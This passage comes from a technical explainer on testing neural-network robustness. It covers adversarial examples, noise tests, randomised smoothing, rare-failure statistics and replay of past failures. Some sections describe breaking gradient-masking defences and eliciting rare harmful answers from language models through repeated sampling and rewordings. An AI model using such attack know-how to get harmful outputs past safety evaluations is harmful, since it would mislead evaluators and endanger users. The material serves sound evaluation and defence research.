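where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors in 1% of draws, there is an error at distance 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical draw of that noise has length 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy images that revealed it.

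Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on real networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies caused errors and used it to calculate the distance to the nearest error, assuming a flat boundary. They compared this distance with that of the nearest error they could find with a gradient-based attack. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained normally and with noise, as well as adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Most results were close to the prediction. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close to the images as the networks' error rates in noise would predict, and no strange property of the boundary is needed to explain them.

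An attack may miss the nearest error, as happened with a photograph of a panda, one of the paper's ImageNet examples. With noise of σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, fairly close to the prediction. But an attack free to produce any wrong label found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024, so a tester who counts only one kind of error can miss a much closer boundary.

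The method is practical because the noise is strong enough to cause errors that a tester can count. At σ = 0.1, a thousand draws would produce about ten errors in the example above. At σ = 0.05, the same boundary would cause about two errors in a million draws. A rough count is enough because the predicted distance changes little with the error rate. It would be 0.26 if the true rate were 0.5% and 0.21 if it were 2%, compared with 0.23 at 1%.

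This insensitivity makes a network's robustness hard to improve. Doubling the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.47 requires cutting the error rate at σ = 0.1 from 1% to about two in a million. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise, about 40% of the test images still had error rates of at least one in a thousand at σ = 0.1. If the boundaries are flat, those images have errors within a distance of 0.31. A network can therefore score almost perfectly on noise while its nearest errors are still very close.

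### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

The flat-boundary prediction is an approximation, but a related result holds for every classifier. Take a clean image x₀, and let x be a random copy of it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let E be any error set, however complicated, and let μ be the probability that x falls in it. If μ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives

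median of d(x, E) ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where d(x, E) is the distance from the noisy copy to the nearest error. The two sides are equal when E is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. (If μ is at least one half, the median is zero, because at least half of the noisy copies are already errors.)

The name comes from an old problem about fences. Of all fields with the same area, a round one needs the shortest fence. In the Gaussian version, probability replaces area, and the half-space replaces the circle. Of all error sets that noise hits equally often, a half-space has the fewest noisy images just outside it. Any other shape, such as many scattered pockets, puts at least as many noisy images within a given distance of an error. The fuller form of the inequality expresses this as

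P(d(x, E) ≤ ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 95% lie within 0.4.

The inequality limits how far a typical *noisy* image can be from the nearest error, but it gives no such precise limit for the clean image. For example, a classifier could be right on every image within 5.71 of the clean image x₀ and wrong on everything farther away. The length of the noise varies slightly around 5.54, so about 1% of noisy copies are misclassified. The median noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, within the limit of 0.23. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as the flat-boundary formula predicts. The clean image could also be much closer to an error than predicted, if it lies beside a region of errors too small for random noise to hit.

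*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had already proved a similar result for an artificial dataset of points on spheres, linking any model's test error to the average distance from a point to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues could apply the idea to real photographs by adding noise, because the distribution of noisy copies is known exactly even though the distribution of photographs isn't. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for the error nearest to each copy. For all five networks they studied, the median distance was already close to the limit, so those networks could become much more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise.

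### Networks that depart from the prediction

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the flat-boundary prediction. The attack had to go farther than predicted to find errors, so the noise failure rate made the network look less robust than it was. An attack that missed closer errors would give the same result, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined this kind of training in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and found no sign that it defeats attacks by spoiling the gradients they use.

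A well-known adversarially trained MNIST digit network departs further from the prediction. Ford and colleagues found that it was less accurate in noise than an ordinary network. At σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Under pepper noise with p = 0.2, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%.

The likely reason is that digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network can learn to round each pixel to black or white. If it rounds at 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't change how a fully black or white pixel is rounded. Gaussian noise has no such limit. With σ = 0.3, it pushes about 5% of these pixels across the threshold, or around 37 in a 28-by-28 image, and the rounding turns each of them into a full-strength black or white speck. The network really is more robust to small changes, even though it is less robust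 to noise.

More recent evidence shows that a network's tolerance of light noise reveals little about its worst-case robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 networks. The table shows four ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The noise is drawn evenly from a range around zero, and the noise columns give the average percentage of noisy copies labelled correctly, counting only images that the network labels correctly without noise. The last column gives accuracy on all test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

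| Training | Clean images | Noise within ±0.03 | Noise within ±0.12 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 94.2 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 0.0 |
| Emphasis on the worst noise draws | 89.9 | 98.7 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 46.3 |

The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks differ by only half a percentage point in accuracy under light noise, but under attack the noise-trained network gets every image wrong while the adversarially trained network gets nearly half right.

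Light noise can't distinguish a network with nearby decision boundaries from one with distant boundaries. Suppose a boundary is flat and an attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 0.03. Coordinated changes can reach a total length of 0.03 × 55.4 = 1.66, so in the worst case the image is safe only if the boundary is farther away than that. But uniform noise within ±0.03 has a standard deviation of only 0.017 and would cross a boundary at distance 0.1 about four times in a billion draws. Networks with boundaries at 0.1 and 1.7 would therefore both pass practically any noise test of this strength. A tester would need Gaussian noise with σ ≈ 0.7 to get a 1% error rate from a boundary at 1.66, and noise that strong would ruin most photographs and lose much of its effect to clipping.

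Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually makes a network robust to noise as well, but that noise training doesn't make it robust to attacks. They treat the added robustness to noise as free, but the adversarially trained network lost 11 points of clean accuracy, and adversarial training, like noise training, lowers accuracy in fog and at low contrast. Ford and colleagues found that noise training moves the nearest errors somewhat farther away, but in the network above those errors evidently remained close enough for an attacker to reach.

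Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain the closeness of errors without referring to noise. They found that images a CIFAR-10 network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same class. The region these images occupy extends in almost every direction, so it comes close to almost every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, though even the most robust networks had regions with far more dimensions than real photographs. The sampling began from random noise, which varies in every direction, and this may have raised the count. The explanation is also compatible with Ford and colleagues' picture, because a half-space extends in every direction too.

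### Checking claimed defences with noise

A noise test is useful for checking a defence because it doesn't depend on gradients. Some defences defeat gradient-based attacks by making the gradient useless without removing the errors. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values to a few levels, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so nearly all the gradients are zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

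Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and found that seven relied on spoiled gradients. When a defence used rounding or a similar step, they ran the network normally but calculated the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. When a defence changed the image randomly, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. With these techniques and one other, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

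Ford and colleagues then tested several published ImageNet defences on Gaussian noise. These included reducing the number of pixel levels, JPEG compression, several ways of removing noise, and random resizing. Other researchers had already shown that none of these methods improved adversarial robustness, and Ford and colleagues found that none improved accuracy in noise either. A noise test is easy to run and would have warned the inventors. In the published version of the paper, Ford and colleagues therefore propose that researchers include test error in noise when they evaluate defences.

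The check can be wrong in both directions. The digit network resists small changes but would fail the check because it does worse in noise. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 network would pass because noise training raised its accuracy under the heavier noise from 47% to 70%, yet it has no robustness to strong attacks. The network trained on the worst noise draws would also pass, since its heavy-noise score was better than the ordinary network's, though far below the adversarially trained one's. It kept 33% accuracy against a 20-step gradient attack, which looks like real robustness, but its accuracy fell to 0% against a different 20-step attack. A defence that doesn't help with noise is therefore suspect, but one that does still needs to be tested with strong attacks.

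Random search can also expose a weak attack. If 100,000 or more random changes within some distance turn up an error, but a gradient-based attack within the same distance finds none, something is wrong with the attack. This is one of five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample showing that the absence of all five doesn't prove a defence is sound.

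### Randomised smoothing

Noise trials can produce a real worst-case guarantee if the tester is willing to change the classifier. In randomised smoothing, a new classifier g labels an image by taking many noisy copies, running the original network f on each, and returning the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define it as

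g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

(The symbol I means that the noise in each value is independent and equally strong.) Suppose f gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then g returns A for every image within distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Nothing in this result depends on how f works, so f can be a network of any size or design.

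The proof looks for the worst possible f. Suppose an attacker changes x by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all classifiers that give A to a share p of the original cloud, the one that gives A to the smallest share of the shifted cloud turns out to be a half-space classifier, with its boundary at right angles to δ. Any other arrangement of the errors loses less when the cloud moves. For the half-space, the share of A after the shift is

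Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half, and so keeps the majority, as long as the length of δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With p = 99% and σ = 0.1, R is 0.23, the same number as in Ford and colleagues' example. In their example, 0.23 was the predicted distance from a clean image to the original network's nearest error, whereas R is a distance within which the averaged classifier's label can't change. The original network may still have an error at a distance of 0.01, but an error region that contains almost none of the noise can't change the averaged classifier's label.

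#### One certified radius

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then 100,000 new ones to find a value that p almost certainly exceeds. Suppose all 100,000 get the same label. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability p¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.001 gives the lower limit for p at 99.9% confidence:

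p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.999931.

Then Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 3.81, so the certified radius is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. If 1,000 of the copies had received other labels, the radius would still be about 2.3σ.

Every copy agreed, so 3.8σ is the largest radius that this number of draws can certify, even for a classifier that always gives the same label. This limit grows slowly with more draws. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 draws that all agree, and a million certify about 4.35σ. Increasing σ also raises the limit, but the network then has to recognise noisier images.

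#### How strong is the guarantee?

Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy ImageNet images. Their best averaged classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified on 49% of images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. For the best classifier at a radius of 1.0, the figures were 37% and 57%, and at 3.0 they were 12% and 44%.

These radii are small if an attacker can change the whole picture. Shifting every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by one grey level out of 255 is a change of length 1.52, three times the first radius. The guarantee is more useful against an attacker who makes large changes to only a few pixels.

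The guarantee also applies only to the averaged classifier, and it covers whether the label is stable, not whether it is correct. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Classifying an image without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the vote was then too close to call for 12% of images, and the program returned no answer for them. An attacker can also cause this by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied, even within the certified radius.

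### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues' radius is still the best possible when the tester knows only how often each label occurs under noise, so recent progress has come from better base networks, better choices of noise, and calculations that need less computing power. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes how earlier proofs, the first based on privacy research, gave smaller radii, and extends the approach to attackers who tamper with the training data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) relies on the fact that smoothing works on any classifier without modification.

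Instead of training the classifier on noise, many current systems clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because f in the theorem can be the diffusion model and classifier combined. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses this approach on ImageNet with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images, much more accurate than any available to Cohen and colleagues.

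The choice of σ is a compromise, because weak noise can't certify large radii and strong noise lowers accuracy. Sun et al. (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ separately for each image. An attacker might change the image in a way that changes σ, so they also smooth the network that picks σ. On ImageNet, they report advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Their experiments use 10,000 noisy copies per image, which limits any single certificate to a radius of 3.2σ.

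The computation needed for certification remains a serious obstacle. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities. They report that this reduces the computation needed to certify an image nearly tenfold, and up to 494-fold on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi. *LipNeXt* takes a rival approach that needs no noise. It builds networks whose output can never change by more than their input does, so a clear lead for one label guarantees a distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. Such networks used to be hard to enlarge, but this design works with more than a billion weights.

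Researchers have often compared smoothing methods by their average certified radius, which is easy to inflate. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is right on a tenth of them, and noise never changes its answer. With 100,000 draws per image, its average radius is 0.38σ, so increasing σ raises it. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius, and show that methods which raised the average made networks less robust on hard images. They recommend reporting the base network's accuracy on noisy copies of each image, which is an ordinary noise test with separate results for each image.

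## How many passed trials are needed before a pass means something?

It takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to exclude a failure rate of one in a thousand, and about 3 million to exclude one in a million. These figures hold only for the kind of input the tester sampled.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It then passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n passes can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate that remains possible solves

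(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a series of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

The last column of the table shows how many failures would occur in 2.5 billion uses at the highest remaining failure rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.5 billion as the reported number of messages ChatGPT receives per day.

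| Trials, all passed | Highest failure rate not excluded | Failures in 2.5 billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 74 million |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 750,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 7,500 |

A single failure in n trials raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. After fixing the fault, the developer needs n new random trials without a failure to bring the limit back to 3/n. Rerunning the old trials isn't enough, because the fix may work only on those.

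The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. A Bayesian tester would start from a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the test. Two common priors meant to express ignorance give upper limits of about 3/n and 1.9/n after n passes. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback therefore recommend using what is already known about the risk. They also warn that a deliberately cautious limit can lead to worse decisions when someone later relies on it.

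How much a pass means also depends on which failure rates the tester is trying to tell apart. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If one model gives harmful answers to 1% of such requests and another to 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to give no harmful answers across all 520, so a perfect score is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to do so, and a perfect score hardly distinguishes the two.

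### Many draws on one image

A million noise draws on one image measure the failure rate for that image and that noise, and the rate can be very different for other images. In the linear example with σ = 0.1, an image at distance 0.5 from the boundary would probably pass all million draws, while an image at distance 0.2 would fail in 2.3% of them. The million passes would also be a poor guide to the first image's failure rate under stronger noise.

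Testing several images many times each doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a tester picks 100 images at random, makes 10,000 noisy copies of each, and the network gets all million right. For any one of those images, the rule of three excludes a failure rate above 0.03%. But if the network always fails on 2.9% of all images and never on the rest, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of containing none of the bad ones. The failure rate across all images could therefore be almost 3%, the same limit the tester would get from one noisy copy of each of the 100 images.

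A million different images with one draw each would lower the limit to three in a million. So a tester who wants to know the overall failure rate should use a new image for each trial. Repeated draws of the same image help identify which images are fragile.

Survey statisticians measure how much information repetition wastes with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

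1 + ρ(k − 1),

where k is the number of trials per image and ρ is the correlation between results on the same image. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials they are worth. With ten draws on each of 100 images and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 trials are worth about 180. If results on the same image always agree, each image counts as a single observation, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out for groups of related questions.

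When every trial passes, the results don't vary, so the tester can't estimate ρ from them. The safe choice is to set n to the number of images. The usual confidence interval doesn't help either, because it has zero width when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for small test sets and for grouped questions.

The same problem affects language models, which can give many different answers to one prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

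Rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to another model, Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million. The most harmful of 25 rewordings raised it to 19%, although none was designed as an attack. Even a million safe answers to the original wording would not have revealed the higher risk.

Published safety results can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined company reports of zero or near-zero counts. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each. Readers can't simply use these numbers as n in the rule of three.

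### Multilevel splitting

Counting only passes and failures ignores how close each pass came to failing. If a network gives the right label 99% probability on one noisy digit and 51% on another, both count as passes, but the second was nearly a failure. Multilevel splitting uses such near misses to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by counting. Kahn and Harris published the method in 1951 for a problem in particle physics, and *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks.

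It needs a continuous score s that is negative for a pass and zero or higher for a failure. For a classifier, they take the network's output for the strongest rival label and subtract its output for the original label. With their main settings, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs, such as noisy copies of an image, and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold that the highest-scoring 10% reach, and discard the rest.
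3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Perturb each copy in 1,000 small random steps, and undo any step that takes its score below the threshold. A further acceptance rule keeps the copies as varied as fresh draws above the threshold would be.
5. Set a higher threshold in the same way and repeat. Once at least 10% of the inputs are failures, record their share and stop.

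If the thresholds before the last step are L₁ to Lₖ, the failure rate is

P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ Lₖ),

where the bar means "given that". Each factor is at least about 10%, so 10,000 inputs are enough to estimate it well. If the method goes through five thresholds and then finds that 40% of the inputs are failures, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million.

The perturbing takes most of the computation. Each threshold requires up to 10 million runs of the network, so the five in this example require up to 50 million. Plain sampling would find about 100 failures in 25 million runs, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 10%, so splitting isn't worth using here. But the number of runs splitting needs grows only with the number of thresholds. For a failure rate of four in a trillion, splitting needs 11 thresholds and up to 110 million runs, while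 plain sampling would need 25 trillion runs.

#### Results

Webb and colleagues first tested multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties that the network should satisfy, and exact verification had shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, taking about three seconds per property. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest violations, even with 10 billion draws per property. Neither method falsely reported a violation of the other 328 properties.

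They then applied uniform noise to images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Where failures were common enough to count, the splitting estimates closely matched those from 5 billion plain random samples and took a few minutes instead of about 20. CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many values as MNIST digits, needed more perturbation steps for similar accuracy. Splitting also agreed with plain sampling on a larger network with about 2 million weights.

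The method relies on the perturbed copies spreading through the whole region above each threshold. If they stay close to the few survivors they came from, the estimate can be wrong. The score also has to rise as inputs get closer to causing a failure. If a network fails only when a precise pattern appears, and the score doesn't rise for inputs that nearly match it, the method will probably miss the failure.

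An estimate of zero doesn't prove that failures are impossible. The search would never end if a property couldn't be violated, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

### Rare outputs of language models

Text is harder to perturb gradually than an image, because changing one token can change the meaning completely. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study of rare events in language models as still at an early stage. Some methods estimate how often random prompts cause a failure, and others estimate how often a single prompt produces a bad answer.

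#### Random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random sequences of tokens to small models with one to four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next one. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion draws, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling was unlikely to produce even one case.

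One method for estimating how often a model produces a rare token records the model's internal state just before it picks a token and splits each state into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent, but the method only ensures they are uncorrelated. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token and corrects for the search.

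However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that a tester wouldn't have these probabilities in practice. It compares the methods without the adjustment and adds a version of multilevel splitting that perturbs the model's internal state instead of the text. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method tended to overestimate. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It also assumes a particular distribution of internal states, and it severely underestimated some probabilities where that distribution fitted badly.

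*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) replaces sampling with calculation. This works better than sampling for simple, wide networks, but the result covers only untrained ones.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply a method closely related to multilevel splitting to models they can access only through prompts, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They turn random numbers into prompts, score each prompt by the length of the answer, and estimate the probability of extremely long answers from as few as 200 evaluations. The probabilities refer to these artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities don't estimate how often extremely long answers occur in use.

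#### One prompt with many possible answers

Liu and colleagues pause the model at intervals, group the partial answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful, and give each group about the same number of continuations. They weight each continuation so that extra copies of a partial answer don't inflate the estimate. The average over many runs is correct regardless of how they form the groups, but poor grouping makes a single run less reliable than plain sampling.

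In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. With one of the best groupings, the estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs, and the method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. But the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the probability being estimated, so a single run could be far off. The 1.24 figure is also rough, because it comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million.

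#### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict how likely the riskiest query in a much larger deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour. They then assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. For example, if the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁸ among 10 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 100, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² among 1,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 10,000. In practice, they fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

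This method was tested on Claude models with queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests of the riskiest query, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% of all the forecasts were too low. The average error in these tests was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by much more.

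Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other wordings that give the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten).

The forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that ten queries are enough to show the trend. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but not on users who change their queries in response to the model's answers.

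## How well does replaying past failures find new ones?

Replaying past failures usually finds a new model's failures faster than random testing, because the new model tends to share many of its predecessor's weaknesses. It works less well if the model has trained on the stored cases, since the model may then pass all of them and still fail on similar ones. Replay also can't find errors on inputs that every earlier model got right, and updates regularly introduce such errors.

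### How to run a replay test

The tester stores each failing input with everything needed to reproduce the failure. For a digit classifier, that means the exact pixel values, saved in a lossless format, the correct label and the version of the network that failed. For an agent, the tester stores a starting situation, such as the angles of a robot's joints, along with the random seeds if the simulator allows the tester to set them.

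If the tester can't reproduce the chance events, one rerun isn't enough. For example, an agent that falls in 20% of its runs from a stored pose will pass a single rerun 80% of the time, and the tester needs 14 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it fall again.

The next step is to remove duplicates. If a car's camera takes 30 pictures a second and the software misses a cyclist for two seconds, the log gains 60 nearly identical failures. Keeping them all wastes computing time and makes one problem look like 60.

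The tester then reruns the whole collection after every change to the model, including the cases that an earlier change fixed, because a later change may break them again.

Software engineers have long replayed past failures to test ordinary programs, a practice they call regression testing. Greca, Miranda and Bertolino (2023), in *State of Practical Applicability of Regression Testing Research*, define it as rerunning earlier tests when the software changes, to check that nothing new has broken. Test collections tend to grow until running them all is impractical. Yoo and Harman (2010), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, survey the usual remedies, which are removing redundant tests, selecting those relevant to a change, and running the most useful ones first. Selection is harder for neural networks because retraining can change all the weights, so any stored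 case might be affected, whereas changing one function in a program affects only the code that depends on it.

### Hard-negative mining

Computer vision researchers began collecting failures to train on them. An early face detector moved a small window across a picture and decided at each position whether the window contained a face. Almost no windows do, and *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) puts the imbalance for detectors of this kind at up to 100,000 background windows for every object. Nobody can hand-pick a small set of background windows that covers everything a detector might mistake for a face.

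In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio trained a face detector on all their faces and a few random background windows, ran it on more pictures, added its false alarms to the training set as non-face examples, and trained it again. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade used the same method to train a neural network in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*. The method later became known as hard-negative mining.

For support vector machines, an older type of classifier, other researchers proved that a version of this procedure reaches the same solution as training on all the data. There is no such proof for neural networks, and Shrivastava and colleagues note that developers usually went through the cycle only once. Their method selects hard examples at every training step. The network scores about 2,000 candidate regions in each picture and trains only on those with the highest loss. It tends to make errors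 on overlapping regions together, so the program keeps the region with the highest loss and discards any other that overlaps it by more than 70%. The method raised one detector's average precision by 2.4 percentage points.

Szegedy and colleagues tried something similar by mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit-recognition network. They kept replacing part of the pool with new examples, which matters because a network can learn a fixed list. The network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best standard technique they cite.

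Training on stored failures makes them less useful for testing. If the post office adds its six misread sevens with crossbars to the training data, the next network will probably read those six correctly, but it may still misread crossbarred sevens written by other people. To find out, the post office would need to keep some of its stored sevens out of the training data.

### Restarting simulated agents from old failures

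Uesato and colleagues measured how much replay helps find failures in agents that rarely fail. Five agents had to keep a simulated humanoid standing, starting from a pose drawn at random from about 60 million, and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. Five others drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall.

The replay test restarted each finished agent from its training failures. Some copies of the humanoid agent had trained with more random noise in their movements than others. The test went through the copies from least to most noisy, replaying each copy's most recent failures first. Ordering the failures only by how recent they were worked slightly worse.

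The table shows the average number of runs each method needed to find a failure, given as the median across the five agents with the range in brackets. The learned predictor is a network that estimates how likely an agent is to fail from a given start.

| Method | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 1,000 (200–2,700) |
| Replay | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | No failures among stored cases |
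| Learned predictor | 33 (19–56) | 5 (3–11) |

Random testing was extremely slow at finding the humanoid's failures. Training took fewer than 300,000 runs, but a tester would need more than 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing the median agent fall at least once. Anyone who tested for fewer runs than they trained could easily conclude that the agent never falls.

Replay was about 11 times faster in the median case and took almost no effort to set up. But 10,000 is still a large number, given that every stored pose had once led to a fall. The agents had learned to cope with nearly all of them. Some of the original falls were probably caused by noise in the agent's movements or by an early agent's general clumsiness, so the poses themselves may not have been very hard.

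Replay found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents. The test ran through all the stored cases and then switched to random sampling, taking 220,000 runs in total. Random testing alone needed at most 180,000 runs for any agent, so at least 40,000 of the 220,000 must have been stored cases that the agent passed.

In driving, replay found no failures. The agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which made them fail about 20 times less often. It also meant that most of the stored failures were on tracks the test would never generate. Fewer than 20 stored cases were usable, and the agents passed them all, so the rest of the test used random sampling.

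Uesato and colleagues explain that an agent can learn to handle the situations it trained on but still fail in others. Suppose a humanoid tends to fall when it starts with its weight far over a bent left knee. Training on several hundred such poses may teach it to recover from those poses and others very close to them. Another pose of the same kind may still make it fall, but a replay test would never try it.

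### Predicting new failures from old ones

The predictor did so much better because it looks for new situations that resemble old failures. It estimates

f(x) = P(the agent fails | it starts from x).

The finished agent fails too rarely to train the predictor on its failures. It fell once in 110,000 runs, so even 300,000 runs would produce only about three falls. Uesato and colleagues instead used the training log, in which earlier, weaker versions of the agent fell far more often. They left out the beginning of training, when agents fail constantly. For each remaining run, the predictor received the starting situation, how far training had progressed and how noisy the agent's movements were, and learned to predict whether the agent had failed.

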